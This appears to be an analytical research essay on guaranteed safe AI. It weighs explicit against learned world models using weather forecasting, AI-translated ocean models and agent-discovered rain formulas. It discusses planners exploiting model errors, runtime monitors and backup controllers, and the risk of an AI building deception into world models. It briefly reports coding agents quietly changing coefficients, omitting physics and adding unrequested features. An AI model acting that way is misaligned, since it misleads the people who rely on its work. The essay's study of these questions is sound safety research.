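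*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) shows this happening with real learned world models. In one task, a planner has to find a way through a door in a wall. Its plans succeeded in 56% of cases after 11 rounds of search, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, although the model predicted better and better results throughout. Some of the final plans ended on the wrong side of the wall. The model's predictions were almost no help in telling failed plans from successful ones, scoring 0.51 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

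The damage varied across the thirteen combinations of model, task and planner that Tian and colleagues tested. In seven, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that the planner had solved earlier in its search. In the other six, it failed on no more than 8%. Tian and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a small network that worked backwards from the predicted states to the actions that should have produced them. The planner then avoided plans whose actions didn't match the ones the network inferred. This greatly raised success in the wall task, to 76%, but it provides no guarantee.

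*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks one plan above another that is better in reality. The paper considers worlds with finitely many states and actions, and planners that can vary their behaviour freely. It proves that every imperfect model is then exploitable, however small its errors, apart from trivial cases and models that happen to rank all plans correctly. The result also holds if the planner considers only plans close to the best.

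The theorem doesn't show that the mistakes are large, so the paper also works out how far ahead a planner can look before serious ones become possible. Let each step be worth between 0 and 1, and let g be the largest misjudgement that people will tolerate. Let δ be the greatest difference, over all situations and actions, between the probabilities that the model and reality give to any event at the next step. The safe horizon is then

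H = ½ [1 + g + √((1 − g)² + 4g/δ)].

With g = 1 and δ = 0.01, H is 11 steps. Reducing δ a hundredfold, to 0.0001, raises H to 101. A more accurate model therefore allows longer plans, but only if it is more accurate at its worst point. RMSE is an average over weather that occurred, so it gives little information about δ.

Both results apply to explicit models too. Kessler's formula, for example, gives no rain from a cloud with less than 0.5 grams of water per cubic metre. A planner told to prevent rain could aim for 0.49 grams, and the model would predict no rain even though a real cloud might well produce some. A person who reads the formula can at least see the loophole. Researchers already search physics-based models for ways to change the weather, as in *Comparative Analysis of Black-Box Optimization Methods for Weather Intervention Design* (2025), so the problem could arise in that work.

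A sound model gives every schedule a true upper limit on the transformer's temperature, so a planner can search a million schedules for the lowest limit without finding one that exceeds its limit. The model may still rank schedules badly, but no schedule it marks as safe will overheat the transformer. If even one limit is false, however, a strong enough search is likely to find it.

When a small change to the starting weather greatly alters a learned model's forecast, the model is not always wrong. *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone* (2026) reports a search of the learned forecaster FuXi for the small changes that would grow fastest. The same changes also grew rapidly in WRF, a physics-based model. But *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (2025) reports that manipulated observations can mislead learned forecasters, and that no weather model yet has certified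 protection against this.

### Has the problem only moved?

Even with a sound model, someone still has to show that the model matches the world, which is Hatfield-Dodds's objection in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds would rather researchers spent the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't. The objection has some weight because Hatfield-Dodds maintains a software-testing tool with about a million users, likes formal verification, and wants it as one method among several.

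Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that using a world model at least makes them explicit. This is true, but explicit assumptions can still be wrong. Ammann gives a more practical reply, proposing conservative bounds, a monitor that checks the model's predictions while the system runs, and a simpler backup controller.

A conservative bound can replace a hard problem with an easier one. Predicting how much power 200 houses will draw in a heat wave is hard. But if each house has a main fuse that limits it to 20 kilowatts, together they can't draw more than 4,000 kilowatts for long, whatever the weather. Checking fuses is much easier than forecasting demand. The drawback is the cost of unused capacity. If the houses never draw more than 600 kilowatts, the bound calls for a line with almost seven times the capacity they need.

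A runtime monitor needs time to detect a moderate error. Say the transformer's alarm sounds when a reading is more than three standard errors, or 4.5 degrees, above the forecast. If the forecast is 2 degrees too low on a hot day, a single reading will set off the alarm only about 5% of the time. The average of nine independent readings has a standard error of 0.5 degrees, so the threshold can drop to 1.5 degrees, and the alarm will catch the error about 84% of the time. But rare conditions may not last long enough for nine independent readings.

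The reserve controller makes up for some of this. In the design Ammann describes, a verifier only has to show, a couple of steps at a time, that the simpler controller could still take over and bring the system back to safety, rather than that the advanced AI controller will always be safe. Suppose the transformer warms by at most 0.5 degrees a minute and the simpler controller needs two minutes to cut the load. The advanced controller can run freely until the transformer reaches 49 degrees, when it must hand over.

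The proof depends on the thermometer, the reserve controller and the limit of 0.5 degrees a minute, not on the forecast, so the advanced controller could plan with the best learned weather forecaster available. Hatfield-Dodds is right that people must still trust a model, but here it is a small one that engineers can test on the transformer itself. The controller can make a transformer safe by cutting its load, but the design is much less useful where there is no safe state to return to, such as after a virus has left the laboratory.

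## Can AI make explicit models competitive again?

People can write a small model by hand, such as one used only to keep a single electrical transformer cool. Most other uses of guaranteed safe AI need much larger models, which have usually taken people decades to write. The prospects for explicit models therefore depend partly on how much of this work AI can do.

Nora Ammann argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that Sutton's bitter lesson counts against heuristics that people hard-code, and in favour of methods that scale well across many processors, such as learning and search. This is a reply to the common reading of the lesson, that symbolic approaches are doomed. An AI system that writes formal models is a product of learning and search, even if it writes equations that people can read.

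Ammann has in mind an AI assistant that would draft parts of a model on request, suggest edits, and look for surprising consequences that help people find the model's errors. Human experts would still audit the result, because an AI system that wrote the whole world model could build its own mistakes, or a deliberate deception, into the standard people use to judge it. Ammann grants that the plan requires people to produce formal models much faster than before. Andrew Dickson, a critic of formal verification, doubts that AI will help enough. He argues that AI is good at proving theorems, but that the hardest work is modelling and specification, and an AI system able to do that might already be too dangerous.

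Ammann seems right about Sutton's essay, which is mostly about how researchers find a good system, not whether anyone can read it. But this doesn't show that readable models will win. Readable models are a subset of all possible models, so

lowest error of any model ≤ lowest error of any readable model.

Requiring a model to be readable can never improve its accuracy when data and search are unlimited, but it can when data is limited, because a formula with a few constants is less likely to fit the noise. How much accuracy people give up for readability has to be measured, and weather and climate models provide some evidence.

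### Neural networks inside the equations

A hybrid model uses learning without giving up the equations of motion. It solves them for the large-scale weather, while a neural network replaces the parametrizations, the fitted formulas for processes too small for the grid. The best-known hybrid is NeuralGCM, which Google researchers presented in *Nature* in 2024. In simplified form, each of its steps adds two terms:

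change in the atmosphere = F(state) + N(column).

F is an equation solver that calculates how pressure differences and the earth's rotation move the air, and how the air carries heat and moisture. N is a neural network that takes one vertical column of air at a time and estimates the combined effect of clouds, rain, radiation and small eddies.

Google's team trained the solver and the network together. They wrote NeuralGCM in JAX, a software library that can calculate how a program's output changes with its inputs and parameters. They could therefore run the model for several simulated days, compare the result with ERA5, and trace the error back through the equations to the network.

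Training the network and the model together matters because a network that does well alone can ruin a running model. Suppose the network adds 0.02 degrees at each step for every degree the air is already too warm. A test of single steps would hardly reveal this, but in the running model the error grows by 2% a step, so an error of 0.1 degrees becomes 5.2 degrees after 200 steps. Training over many steps penalizes the network for this growth.

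NeuralGCM's single forecasts were about as accurate as GraphCast's for the first few days. Its ensemble beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on most measures out to 15 days, although its grid spacing was about 140 km. This version simulated 70,000 days of weather in 24 hours on one of Google's TPU chips. X-SHiELD, a physics-based model with a grid spacing of about 3 km, simulated 19 days in the same time on 13,824 processor cores. Much of the difference comes from the coarser grid, but NeuralGCM can forecast well on such a grid because of the network.

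The long simulations were less reliable. Google's team ran a coarser version of NeuralGCM with observed ocean temperatures, starting from 37 different dates in 1980. Only 22 runs stayed stable for the full 40 years, though those followed the observed climate well. In the tests described earlier, NeuralGCM handled energy transfer and a warmer ocean better than most pure networks, but its developers warn that it does not extrapolate to substantially different climates.

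A model can keep its equations of motion and still compete with pure networks, at least those of 2024. This is good evidence against the simplest reading of the weather result, that the equations themselves were the handicap. It helps a verifier less, because someone would still have to limit what N can do, and N covers the clouds and rain that the IFS already represented least well. But N is probably easier to limit than GraphCast, because N takes only one column of air as input, whereas a single message in GraphCast can cross an ocean.

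Hybrids have had some practical success since then. In 2025, India's agriculture ministry sent about 38 million farmers forecasts of the monsoon's arrival that were based partly on NeuralGCM. But Google's main weather model, WeatherNext 3, is a pure neural network. In November 2026, Schmidt described climate models with successful learned parametrizations as still "a little thin on the ground" and mostly experimental. One reason is that most climate models are written in Fortran and most machine learning in Python, and connecting the two is harder than it looks. Another is that learned components blow up or produce nonsense more often than ordinary parametrizations do.

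The two problems are related. *legoESM* (Gentine, Balwada and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers usually connect a trained network to a Fortran model through a one-way bridge. The network's output enters the model, but developers cannot trace the model's errors back to the network, so they cannot train the two together.

Rewriting the model in JAX makes this possible but does not always give useful gradients, which measure how a small change in each parameter would affect the result. In a chaotic system, gradients over a long simulation can grow without limit or vanish. Thresholds can also produce zero gradients. Kessler's formula predicts no rain from a cloud well below its threshold, even if its constants change slightly. If such a cloud does rain, the gradient is still zero, so the error gives training no signal that the threshold is too high.

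The learned part of a hybrid can be readable. Gentine and colleagues cite work by Grundner, Beucler and others, who used equation discovery, a computer search for a formula that fits the data, to reduce a climate model's errors in cloud cover. This is close to what Ammann proposes, because the search relies on computation but produces an explicit formula.

### Translating an ocean model

AI agents can also write the code for explicit models. They might translate an existing model into a modern programming language, make it run faster, or make it more accurate. These achievements are easy to confuse. A perfect translation keeps all the errors of the original, and extra speed improves a forecast only if someone uses it, for example to run the model on a finer grid.

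*An Ocean Model Ported by a Large Language Model* (Koldunov, Cheedela and colleagues, 2026) describes a translation of FESOM2, an ocean and sea ice model that climate researchers use. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, translated the part the team needed, about 74,000 lines of Fortran, into C and then into a form of C++ that also runs on graphics chips. The work took weeks. According to Schmidt, other groups have spent years and millions of dollars on such translations.

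The most important instruction was to translate line by line and never to improve anything. An earlier attempt had failed because small improvements accumulated. One replaced a lookup table with an approximate formula, and another divided by a ratio of volumes where the original multiplied by a ratio of areas. Each change gave plausible output and took a long time to find. In a literal translation, any difference in behaviour is a mistake, so nobody has to argue about whether it is better physics.

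The agent still made mistakes, and the most expensive one involved a single constant. The model steps forward by combining the current rate of change with the previous one:

new value = old value + Δt × [(1.5 + ε) × current rate − (0.5 + ε) × previous rate].

Here Δt is the length of the step, and a small positive ε damps oscillations that would otherwise grow. The Fortran code sets ε at 0.1, but the translation had 0.000000001, a wrong value that the agent took from a comment in the code. The Arctic Ocean became unstable only after about 110 simulated days, and only with the long time steps that researchers use in practice.

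A simple wave shows how short steps can hide such an error. If ε is almost zero and each step covers about a twentieth of the wave's cycle (0.3 radians), the wave grows roughly elevenfold in 1,000 steps. If the steps are a third as long, the wave grows by only 8% over the same time, which now takes 3,000 steps. After finding the error, Koldunov and colleagues required the agent to quote the file, line and value for every claim it made about the Fortran code. They also tested the model with full-length steps over one to two simulated years.

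They compared five-year averages from the C and Fortran versions. They could not require an exact match, because different compilers round numbers differently and the ocean is chaotic. Surface temperatures typically differed by 0.006 degrees, and the deep ocean showed no drift between the versions. Sea ice speed matched least well, with a correlation of about 0.92. They could test the second translation more strictly. They ran each new piece of code on the same input as its C counterpart and required a difference of exactly zero on ordinary processors. The complete model then matched the C version in every byte over a simulated year of 17,280 steps.

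The C version was about as fast as the Fortran. The version for graphics chips was at first 3.8 times slower than an ordinary computing node. After the agent reduced data copying and reorganized the main calculations, this version was 1.6 to 3.7 times faster on detailed grids.

A 3.7-fold speed-up is useful but small compared with the advantage of learned models. Halving the grid spacing takes eight times the computation, so a model with this speed-up could use a grid only about 1.5 times finer in the same time. The same speed-up would cut the 600,000-fold difference in computation between HRES and a trained network to about 160,000-fold.

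*FESOM2-JAX v1.0* (2026) presents another translation of the same model, into Python with JAX. In a simulation of 1958 to 2019, its average state differed from the Fortran version's by about a hundredth as much as either differed from observations. This is excellent evidence that the translation is faithful and that it did not improve the model. If the original were 0.5 degrees too warm somewhere, the new version's temperature there would typically be within about 0.005 degrees of the original's.

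But the JAX version makes the model much easier to improve, because it can calculate gradients. Suppose researchers want to know how a parameter affects the average ocean temperature, and the parameter can have a different value at each of 130,000 points on the surface. With the Fortran model, they would have to change the value at one point at a time and run the simulation 130,000 times. The JAX version can calculate the effects of all these changes in a single backward pass through the simulation, which takes more computation than an ordinary run but far less than 130,000 runs. Researchers could then fit the explicit model to data much as they train a neural network.

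### An Earth system model from a specification

Gentine and colleagues went further with legoESM, a collection of interchangeable models of the atmosphere, ocean, land and sea ice. Scientists wrote a specification that fixed the units, the quantities the code must conserve, and the tests each part must pass. AI agents, mostly Claude, then wrote the code. After nine months, the project had about 620,000 lines of model code and 824,000 lines of tests. Users can choose among more than 160 parametrizations, and adding one takes days instead of months.

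The agents also hallucinated, sometimes subtly, so a second agent based on OpenAI's Codex reviewed every substantial change. Using a separately trained model makes sense because a copy of the first model may share its misconceptions and could therefore miss far more errors. The second agent often found subtle errors and poor judgements.

The team also compared parts of legoESM with trusted older programs. The ocean code could match the older model to three or four digits almost everywhere and still be badly wrong in a few cells next to underwater ridges. Those cells strongly affect how much water flows around Antarctica. The team found such errors by adding up each force separately over whole regions and comparing the totals. The comparison also showed that the agents had left out fresh water from rivers and changed some coefficients to keep the model stable.

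The agents still needed human supervision. Without it, they added features nobody wanted, spent computing time on irrelevant problems and often lost track of the goal. This is closer to Ammann's picture of an assistant working with experts than to the idea of AI writing a model on its own.

In an idealized ocean basin, legoESM's surface temperatures were still within about 0.005 degrees of those from NEMO, an established ocean model, after 360 days. Its atmosphere was less accurate. The team ran a simulation from 1979 to 2014 with observed ocean temperatures and checked the results for December 2001. The air near the ground was 2.5 degrees too cold on average, and there was about 10% too little rain. The team had not yet calibrated the atmosphere, and they describe the project as a demonstration of an architecture, not a finished model.

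Calibration can help a lot in some places. The team used gradients to reduce an average error in land surface temperature from 1.09 to 0.30 degrees, although they measured the improvement against the same ERA5 data used for tuning. They also tuned ten parametrizations of storm clouds to match more detailed simulations. One scheme's error fell to about a third of its original value, most changed little, and two became slightly worse. So the error often comes from the form of the equation, which better constants can't fix.

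None of these results shows that an explicit model forecasts better than a learned one. The researchers judged the FESOM2 translations by their agreement with the original. The legoESM team mainly compared its model with established models and observations, not with GraphCast or its successors. A neural network can replace legoESM's whole atmosphere, and the team mentions doing this to compare AI weather models. That shows the framework is flexible, but it doesn't measure how well legoESM's own equations forecast.

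Writing code faster also makes guarantees harder, because people still have to check the code. At an invented but generous rate of 200 lines an hour, one person would need 3,100 hours to read legoESM's model code, or about a year and a half of full-time work. By then the agents could have rewritten much of it. The C version of FESOM2 would take only 100 hours, because it includes just the options the researchers used and has about 20,000 lines. An agent may therefore help a human auditor more by cutting a general model down to what one task needs than by adding features.

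### Looking for better formulas

Lamb tested directly whether agents can make an explicit model more accurate, using the formulas for rain formation discussed earlier. Lamb measured accuracy against detailed simulations of colliding droplets in 819 clouds, which differed in water content, average droplet size, and how much the droplet sizes varied. Lamb used 719 of the clouds for fitting and kept 100 for the final test.

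Ten language models each wrote ten formulas without human help, then revised each one over four rounds using its errors on the fitting simulations. Nineteen of the 100 revised formulas beat the strongest published one, Seifert and Beheng's from 2001, on the held-out clouds. But when Lamb also refitted the older formula's eight constants to the same simulations, only two of the 100 still beat it, both from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

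The refitted baseline matters because the agents could adjust their formulas to these particular simulations, while Seifert and Beheng had calibrated theirs to something else. If a new formula outperforms the published version, we can't tell whether it has a better form or just more suitable constants. Refitting the old formula rules out the second explanation.

The scores of the best agent formula show how large the effect is:

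| Measure (lower is better) | Published formula | Same formula, refitted | Best agent formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative error in the amount of rain | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Error in when rain begins (minutes) | 7.7 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| Average percentage error in the amount of rain | 191 | 47 | 48 |

On the first measure, the agent improved on the published formula by 0.10, but refitting that formula would have gained 0.08 on its own. The remaining 0.02 is slightly overstated because it comes from the best of 100 attempts. On the percentage measure, which gives more weight to moments with very little rain, the new formula was slightly worse than the refitted one.

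The winning formula is mostly a modification of Seifert and Beheng's. One of its changes concerns how fast falling raindrops sweep up cloud droplets. The agent made this rate proportional to

(average droplet mass / 1.3 × 10⁻¹¹ kg)^0.25.

A meteorologist can read the formula, see that doubling the droplets' mass raises the rate by 19%, and ask whether that is plausible. The formula is more accurate than the original and nearly as fast and readable, with 67 arithmetic operations per step compared with 66.

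Lamb also compared the explicit formulas with neural networks for the same process. The networks' advantage over the published formulas often shrank or disappeared once the formulas were refitted, and the formulas needed much less computation. The comparison is somewhat unfair to one network, SuperdropNet, because the agent that rebuilt it could not reproduce its published accuracy. Even so, SuperdropNet best predicted when rain would begin.

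This is the clearest sign that explicit models can still compete, but it concerns one process with four main variables and a detailed simulation to learn from. The held-out clouds came from the same range of conditions as the training clouds, so the test shows little about unusual clouds. Lamb also warns that the ranking could change inside a full weather model.

GraphCast's developers fitted all its parameters to 39 years of ERA5, while the IFS has no comparable way to fit all its constants at once. A fairer test of the equations would compare GraphCast with a physics-based model fitted to the same record. Translating physics-based models into JAX makes such a test more practical. Fitting the constants this way might narrow the gap, but the mixed results from tuning legoESM's treatment of storm clouds suggest that it would not close it.

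Generating and revising all 100 formulas cost about $51 at list prices, which gives some support to Ammann's argument from search. When Lamb let two of the language models continue for twelve rounds of revision instead of four, both found better formulas. But four rounds gave a statistically significant improvement for only one of the ten language models, and Lamb says it is unclear whether agents can find new physics or mainly recombine existing ideas. The choice of language model mattered more than the revisions, so better models may help explicit modelling more than longer searches with the current ones.

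### What machine-checked proofs add

AI is also getting better at writing proofs that a computer can check. Ammann notes that the success rate on miniF2F, a collection of formal mathematics problems, rose from 26% to 63% in a year, and AI systems have improved far beyond that since. This progress helps the verifier in guaranteed safe AI, which has to prove that a plan meets the specification according to the world model. It also partly confirms Dickson's objection, because improving the prover does not improve the world model.

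Kessler's rain formula is a simple example. It adds to the rain exactly what it takes from the cloud, so

cloud water + rain = constant.

An AI system could prove this for every possible cloud, and a computer could check the proof. But the proof would hold whether rain starts at 0.5 grams of cloud water per cubic metre, as Kessler assumed, or at 0.91, as Lamb found by refitting. Choosing between these values requires evidence from real clouds.

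## How closely does weather resemble the fields where guarantees are wanted?

The weather argument rests on the assumption that the fields where safety guarantees are needed are harder to model explicitly than the atmosphere, which is true of only some of them. Defenders of guaranteed safe AI often name four uses: running power grids, managing supply chains, proving that software and hardware work as intended, and screening orders for synthetic DNA so that nobody can buy the parts of a dangerous virus. The table compares these with weather, and its last column gives the kind of model that each difference favours.

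| | Weather | Power grids | Supply chains | Software and hardware | DNA screening | Difference favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known laws | Yes, but not at the scale of clouds | Yes for the network, no for demand | Few beyond counting stock | Complete for code, because people wrote the rules | Chemistry yes, effects on the body mostly no | Explicit for code and networks, learned for demand and biology |
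| Amount of data | Decades of global public records | Plentiful, often private | Split between companies | Cheap tests, few serious flaws | Many sequences, few measured harms | Explicit, except for demand |
| Daily scoring against outcomes | Yes, worldwide | Yes for demand, no for blackouts | Yes for deliveries, no for crises | Quick for crashes, slow for hidden flaws | Almost none for the worst harms | Explicit |
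| Chaos | Strong | Weak in normal operation | Moderate | None in the usual sense | Weak for whether two proteins bind | Explicit, because bounds stay narrow |
| People who react | Hardly any | Customers and traders | Buyers and suppliers | Attackers | Attackers | Explicit, if it allows for every reaction |
| Stability over time | Fixed laws, slowly changing climate | New equipment every year | Sudden changes in prices and suppliers | Frequent updates, all in writing | Fixed biology, new designs | Explicit where someone records the changes, otherwise neither |

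By these rough judgements, software is easier than weather in most respects, while the biology behind DNA screening is harder in several. "Harder than weather" therefore describes the group as a whole poorly.

### Where the differences matter most

A programming language's rules state exactly what each instruction should do, and nothing is too small for a model based on them to represent. A network trained on past runs of a program could at best imitate what the rules already give. Verified software has also done well in practice. In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for the ARIA programme of that name, Ammann cites a project by the US defence research agency DARPA in which verified components, such as the operating-system core seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real machines, including a manned helicopter. But the work needed for a proof has historically grown steeply with the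 size of the system.

Even for software, the rules describe a design and not the physical chip. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that people have hacked formally verified systems through the physical properties of their hardware. In the Rowhammer attack, a program reads one row of memory cells so often that bits flip in the next row, which should be impossible under the program's rules. Andrew Dickson gives a similar example from the Perseverance mission to Mars, where engineers had a proof that the lander's software would run as designed but not that the lander would land safely.

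A power grid involves both kinds of problem. Once engineers know how much power people will use, they can calculate the load on each line from well-tested equations, but they have no equation for demand itself. Forty years of hourly readings give about 350,000 values for demand, which is plenty for a network to learn from. If the region has a major blackout once a decade, the same record contains only four blackouts. A learned model is therefore a natural choice for predicting demand, and an explicit model for checking whether the lines can carry it.

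The largest difference from weather is that people in these fields can react to the model. If a supplier forecasts a shortage, customers may order extra stock and cause one. Attackers look for the cases that a model gets wrong, so its average accuracy on past cases is a poor guide to how well it will hold up against them. An explicit model can avoid this problem by allowing for everything an attacker could do, but leaving out a single kind of attack, such as Rowhammer, is enough to defeat it.

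### Does chaos take weather out of scope?

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* limits the approach to fields that have a solid science and are not dominated by chaos. Taken literally, this limit excludes weather forecasting, so a defender could reply that the contest between GraphCast and HRES is irrelevant.

That reply is only partly convincing. Chaos explains why a proven bound on next week's weather would be too wide to use, but it doesn't explain why learned forecasters won, since both kinds of forecaster face the same chaos. A more likely reason is that errors in the approximate formulas made the physics-based forecasts drift. Models in fields without chaos can also rely on approximate formulas. A chemical plant, for example, may respond smoothly to every adjustment and still depend on a reaction that engineers describe with a fitted formula. With enough data, a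 network might well predict that plant better than a physics-based model would.

Ammann also excludes problems that depend on what individual people do, unless their actions average out. Whether they average out can be hard to know in advance. Suppose N homes each use 1 kilowatt on average, with a standard deviation of σ, and any two homes have a correlation of r. The standard deviation of their total use is

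σ √(N + N(N − 1)r).

With 10,000 homes, σ = 1 kilowatt and r = 0, the standard deviation of total demand is 100 kilowatts, or 1% of the expected total. If r is 0.1, because the same heat wave affects everyone, it is about 3,160 kilowatts, or 32%. A model that assumed independence would badly underestimate this variation on the days when the grid is under most strain.

Other proposals in the same family are broader. Dalrymple and colleagues list among their example uses a "climate agent" that would propose ways to engineer the climate and verify that they stabilize it without harming ecosystems. Long-run averages are less sensitive to chaos than a particular day's weather, but the model would still need formulas for clouds and would have to apply them under interventions that nobody has tried. It is hard to see how this fits Ammann's requirement of a solid science.

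The 2026 plan lists climate and weather prediction among possible applications, but Ammann suggests that for such scientific modelling the aim may have to shift "from correctness to consistency". Consistency presumably means that the parts of a model agree with each other and with its stated assumptions. For example, Kessler's formula conserves water whether or not its constants are right. Checking for consistency would help scientists find mistakes, but a consistent model could still produce a wrong forecast.

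So the scope statement excludes weather from the fields where Ammann promises guarantees. This is also a concession, because if explicit models struggle wherever the science has gaps or people act together, many situations in which powerful AI could do harm are out of scope too. Ammann accepts this for chatbots, and hopes that many narrow applications sharing one method will together cover a lot.

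### Incomplete laws and unknown starting conditions

Dickson's objections about incomplete laws and unmeasured starting conditions apply even without chaos. Meteorology has both problems, which is why it relies on parametrizations and data assimilation.

Ammann replies that a sound model doesn't need complete starting data, because it can begin with a range of possible states and show that none of them leads to harm. How well this works depends on whether differences between the states grow. In the simplest case, where each step multiplies a difference by a,

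range after n steps = |a|ⁿ × range at the start.

If a room's temperature is uncertain by 4 degrees and each step multiplies that uncertainty by a = 0.5, the uncertainty after four steps is 0.25 degrees. With a = 1.5, it is about 20 degrees. Dickson's point about starting conditions therefore applies strongly to weather but only weakly to systems that settle by themselves.

The disagreement over incomplete laws is clearest in DNA screening. Dickson claims that predicting precisely how a new virus will affect someone would require simulating the whole body at the level of molecules. Ammann agrees that this is impossible but says that a guarantee needs much less. To show that a virus cannot infect people, it would be enough to check whether each protein the virus can make, paired with each protein on the surface of human cells, could let the virus in. Each check would cover a patch of cell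 membrane with a radius of only about 100 nanometres.

To use invented round numbers, if a virus has 30 proteins and human cells have 3,000 relevant surface proteins, there are 90,000 pairs to check. That is a large but finite job, and it doesn't require predicting a patient's symptoms. The bound is deliberately too strict, and Ammann notes that it would also forbid some useful gene therapies. Ammann's fuller proposal would therefore allow a suspicious sequence only if scientists had an antibody that neutralizes its protein. Ammann says this is beyond current capabilities.

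This is a good reply to the demand for a simulated body, but it leaves two difficulties. A sequence can be dangerous without helping a virus enter a human cell, for example by making a virus that destroys crops. Each of the 90,000 checks also requires predicting whether a pair of proteins interacts. The best tools for predicting protein shapes are neural networks, so the checks would probably rely on learned models with no proven limit on their errors. If one check wrongly clears the pair that lets the virus in, the guarantee fails.

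Dalrymple and colleagues also mention a much less ambitious specification, that a DNA synthesizer provably cannot make certain pathogens. If the forbidden sequences are on a list, the machine only has to compare each order with the list, and a proof about that comparison needs almost no biology. Such a proof would not protect against a new pathogen. Dickson is right about the ambitious guarantee and Ammann is right that useful smaller ones exist, so much depends on which threats people have in mind.

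### Does dangerous AI imply accurate world models?

Dalrymple and colleagues also respond to the concern that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. They point out that in many of the most worrying scenarios, an AI system makes complicated plans and carries them out reliably. If AI can become that dangerous, they argue, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible.

This argument works fairly well against someone who fears such an AI and also thinks the world is unpredictable in principle, but it shows only that an accurate model could exist in some form. GraphCast forecasts the weather accurately, yet nobody has turned its parameters into equations that an expert could audit. An AI system might likewise predict the results of its plans very well using knowledge that nobody else can read.

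A plan can also succeed with less knowledge than a guarantee requires. A burglar needs to find only one unlocked window, while a guard who promises that nobody can get in must be right about all of them. Suppose each has a 99% chance of being right about any window, independently of the other windows. The window the burglar chooses will then be unlocked 99% of the time, but in a building with 100 windows the guard will be right about all of them only 37% of the time. The burglar can also try another window after a mistake. Similarly, a dangerous AI could correct its plan as it went along, without a model that was accurate about everything it might do.

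Dalrymple and colleagues partly recognize the gap. They doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both interpretable and highly accurate, since such a model would amount to a general AI. They also accept that there may sometimes be "a fundamental trade-off between interpretability and predictive accuracy". Language models might help by writing the world model as a readable program, but they expect predictive accuracy to be one of the main challenges there too.

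To handle human behaviour, they propose a world model that lists everything a person might do, rather than predicting what the person will do, and a verifier that checks that the plan is safe in every case. This keeps the model readable, but it can make the system too cautious to be useful. Suppose a self-driving car is passing a pedestrian who stands one metre from its lane and could run into it at 3 metres per second. The car has a third of a second to stop. Even if it reacts instantly and slows by 8 metres per second every second, it can stop in time only if it is travelling at about 10 km/h or less. A car that followed this rule would have to drive that slowly along every busy street, while one that used an accurate learned model of pedestrians could go faster, but without a proof that its plan was safe.

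The same paper offers a more hopeful comparison. The rules of chess are much simpler than a strategy for playing it well, so a readable model of a field may be easier to write than a readable version of an AI's skill in it. The laws of the atmosphere are short too, but they are less complete than the rules of chess, since a forecaster who has the laws of motion still needs approximate formulas for clouds. The comparison is therefore most encouraging for software, where the rules are complete, as they are in chess. Dalrymple and colleagues say the question has to be settled by experience in each field.

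### Is weather typical of other sciences?

Planetary orbits provide a cleaner test of whether accurate prediction brings a readable law with it, because everyone knows what the law should be. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on simulated orbits, and it learned to predict them well. They then trained it further to give the force on a planet, and had a computer search for a formula that matched its answers. The right formula is Newton's:

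force = G × mass₁ × mass₂ / distance².

The search found formulas that made no physical sense and differed between samples of solar systems. The network had apparently learned ways to continue an orbit without learning the single law behind all orbits.

Weather networks may have learned more physics than this. For example, the version of AIFS trained only on observations recovered the relation between wind and pressure. But the orbit experiment still supports the objection to Dalrymple and colleagues' argument, because a short, accurate explicit model of the orbits exists and the network didn't supply it. A learned model also has little to offer in this case, since Newton's law already predicts these simulated orbits as accurately as anyone needs.

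Research on fluid equations gives another reason not to generalize from weather. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning for fluid-related partial differential equations* (2024), Nick McGreivy and Ammar Hakim (not the Hakim who tested Pangu-Weather) reviewed papers that use machine learning to solve such equations. Of 76 papers that claimed to outperform a standard numerical method, 60 used a weak baseline. They also found signs that researchers often leave negative results unpublished.

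A baseline can be weak because the standard method computes a more accurate solution than the comparison needs. Suppose a network is 100 times faster than a conventional solver for a two-dimensional flow, but less accurate. On a grid four times coarser in each direction, the solver has a sixteenth as many points and needs about a quarter as many time steps, so it runs about 64 times faster. If its accuracy then matches the network's, the network is only about 1.6 times faster.

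The weather result is much harder to dismiss in this way, because ECMWF had spent decades improving the baseline. Most work on fluid equations treats their exact solution as the right answer, so a network can be faster than a good solver but can't show that the equations are wrong. Weather forecasts have to match the real atmosphere, so the explicit model's approximations count against it. Calculating the flows in a power grid is closer to solving known equations, while predicting demand is closer to forecasting weather.

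Protein structure is the best-known case that resembles weather. Physicists know the laws that govern how a protein folds, but calculating the result directly usually takes too much computation. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won the field's blind prediction contest by a wide margin, after training on a public archive of structures that laboratories had measured over decades. In both weather and protein folding, the explicit methods relied on approximations and the learned ones had a large record of good answers to train on. These two successes suggest that learned models will probably be more accurate than explicit ones in other fields with both features, though two cases don't establish a rule. The comparison fits less well for supply chains, which mostly lack a shared record, and for verified software, which doesn't need approximations.

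### What the UK programme works on now

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027, was meant to test guarantees in physical fields. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes an early call for applications in areas such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications. The programme has since moved away from most of this.

In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then director of the Safeguarded AI programme, explained that general AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA therefore cancelled its plan to fund a separate team to develop AI for the programme, and moved £18 million to a toolkit that AI agents and people can use to write models and check proofs. According to *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA then dropped a planned second call for physical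 applications, let the existing projects finish, and made cybersecurity the main application. Ammann has replaced Dalrymple, who is now an adviser.

ARIA now funds eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* describes a rolling call for more, open since September 2026, that offers £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team. Each team must build security software with machine-checked proofs of its main properties, under clearly stated assumptions about attackers. A separate team will then try to break the software.

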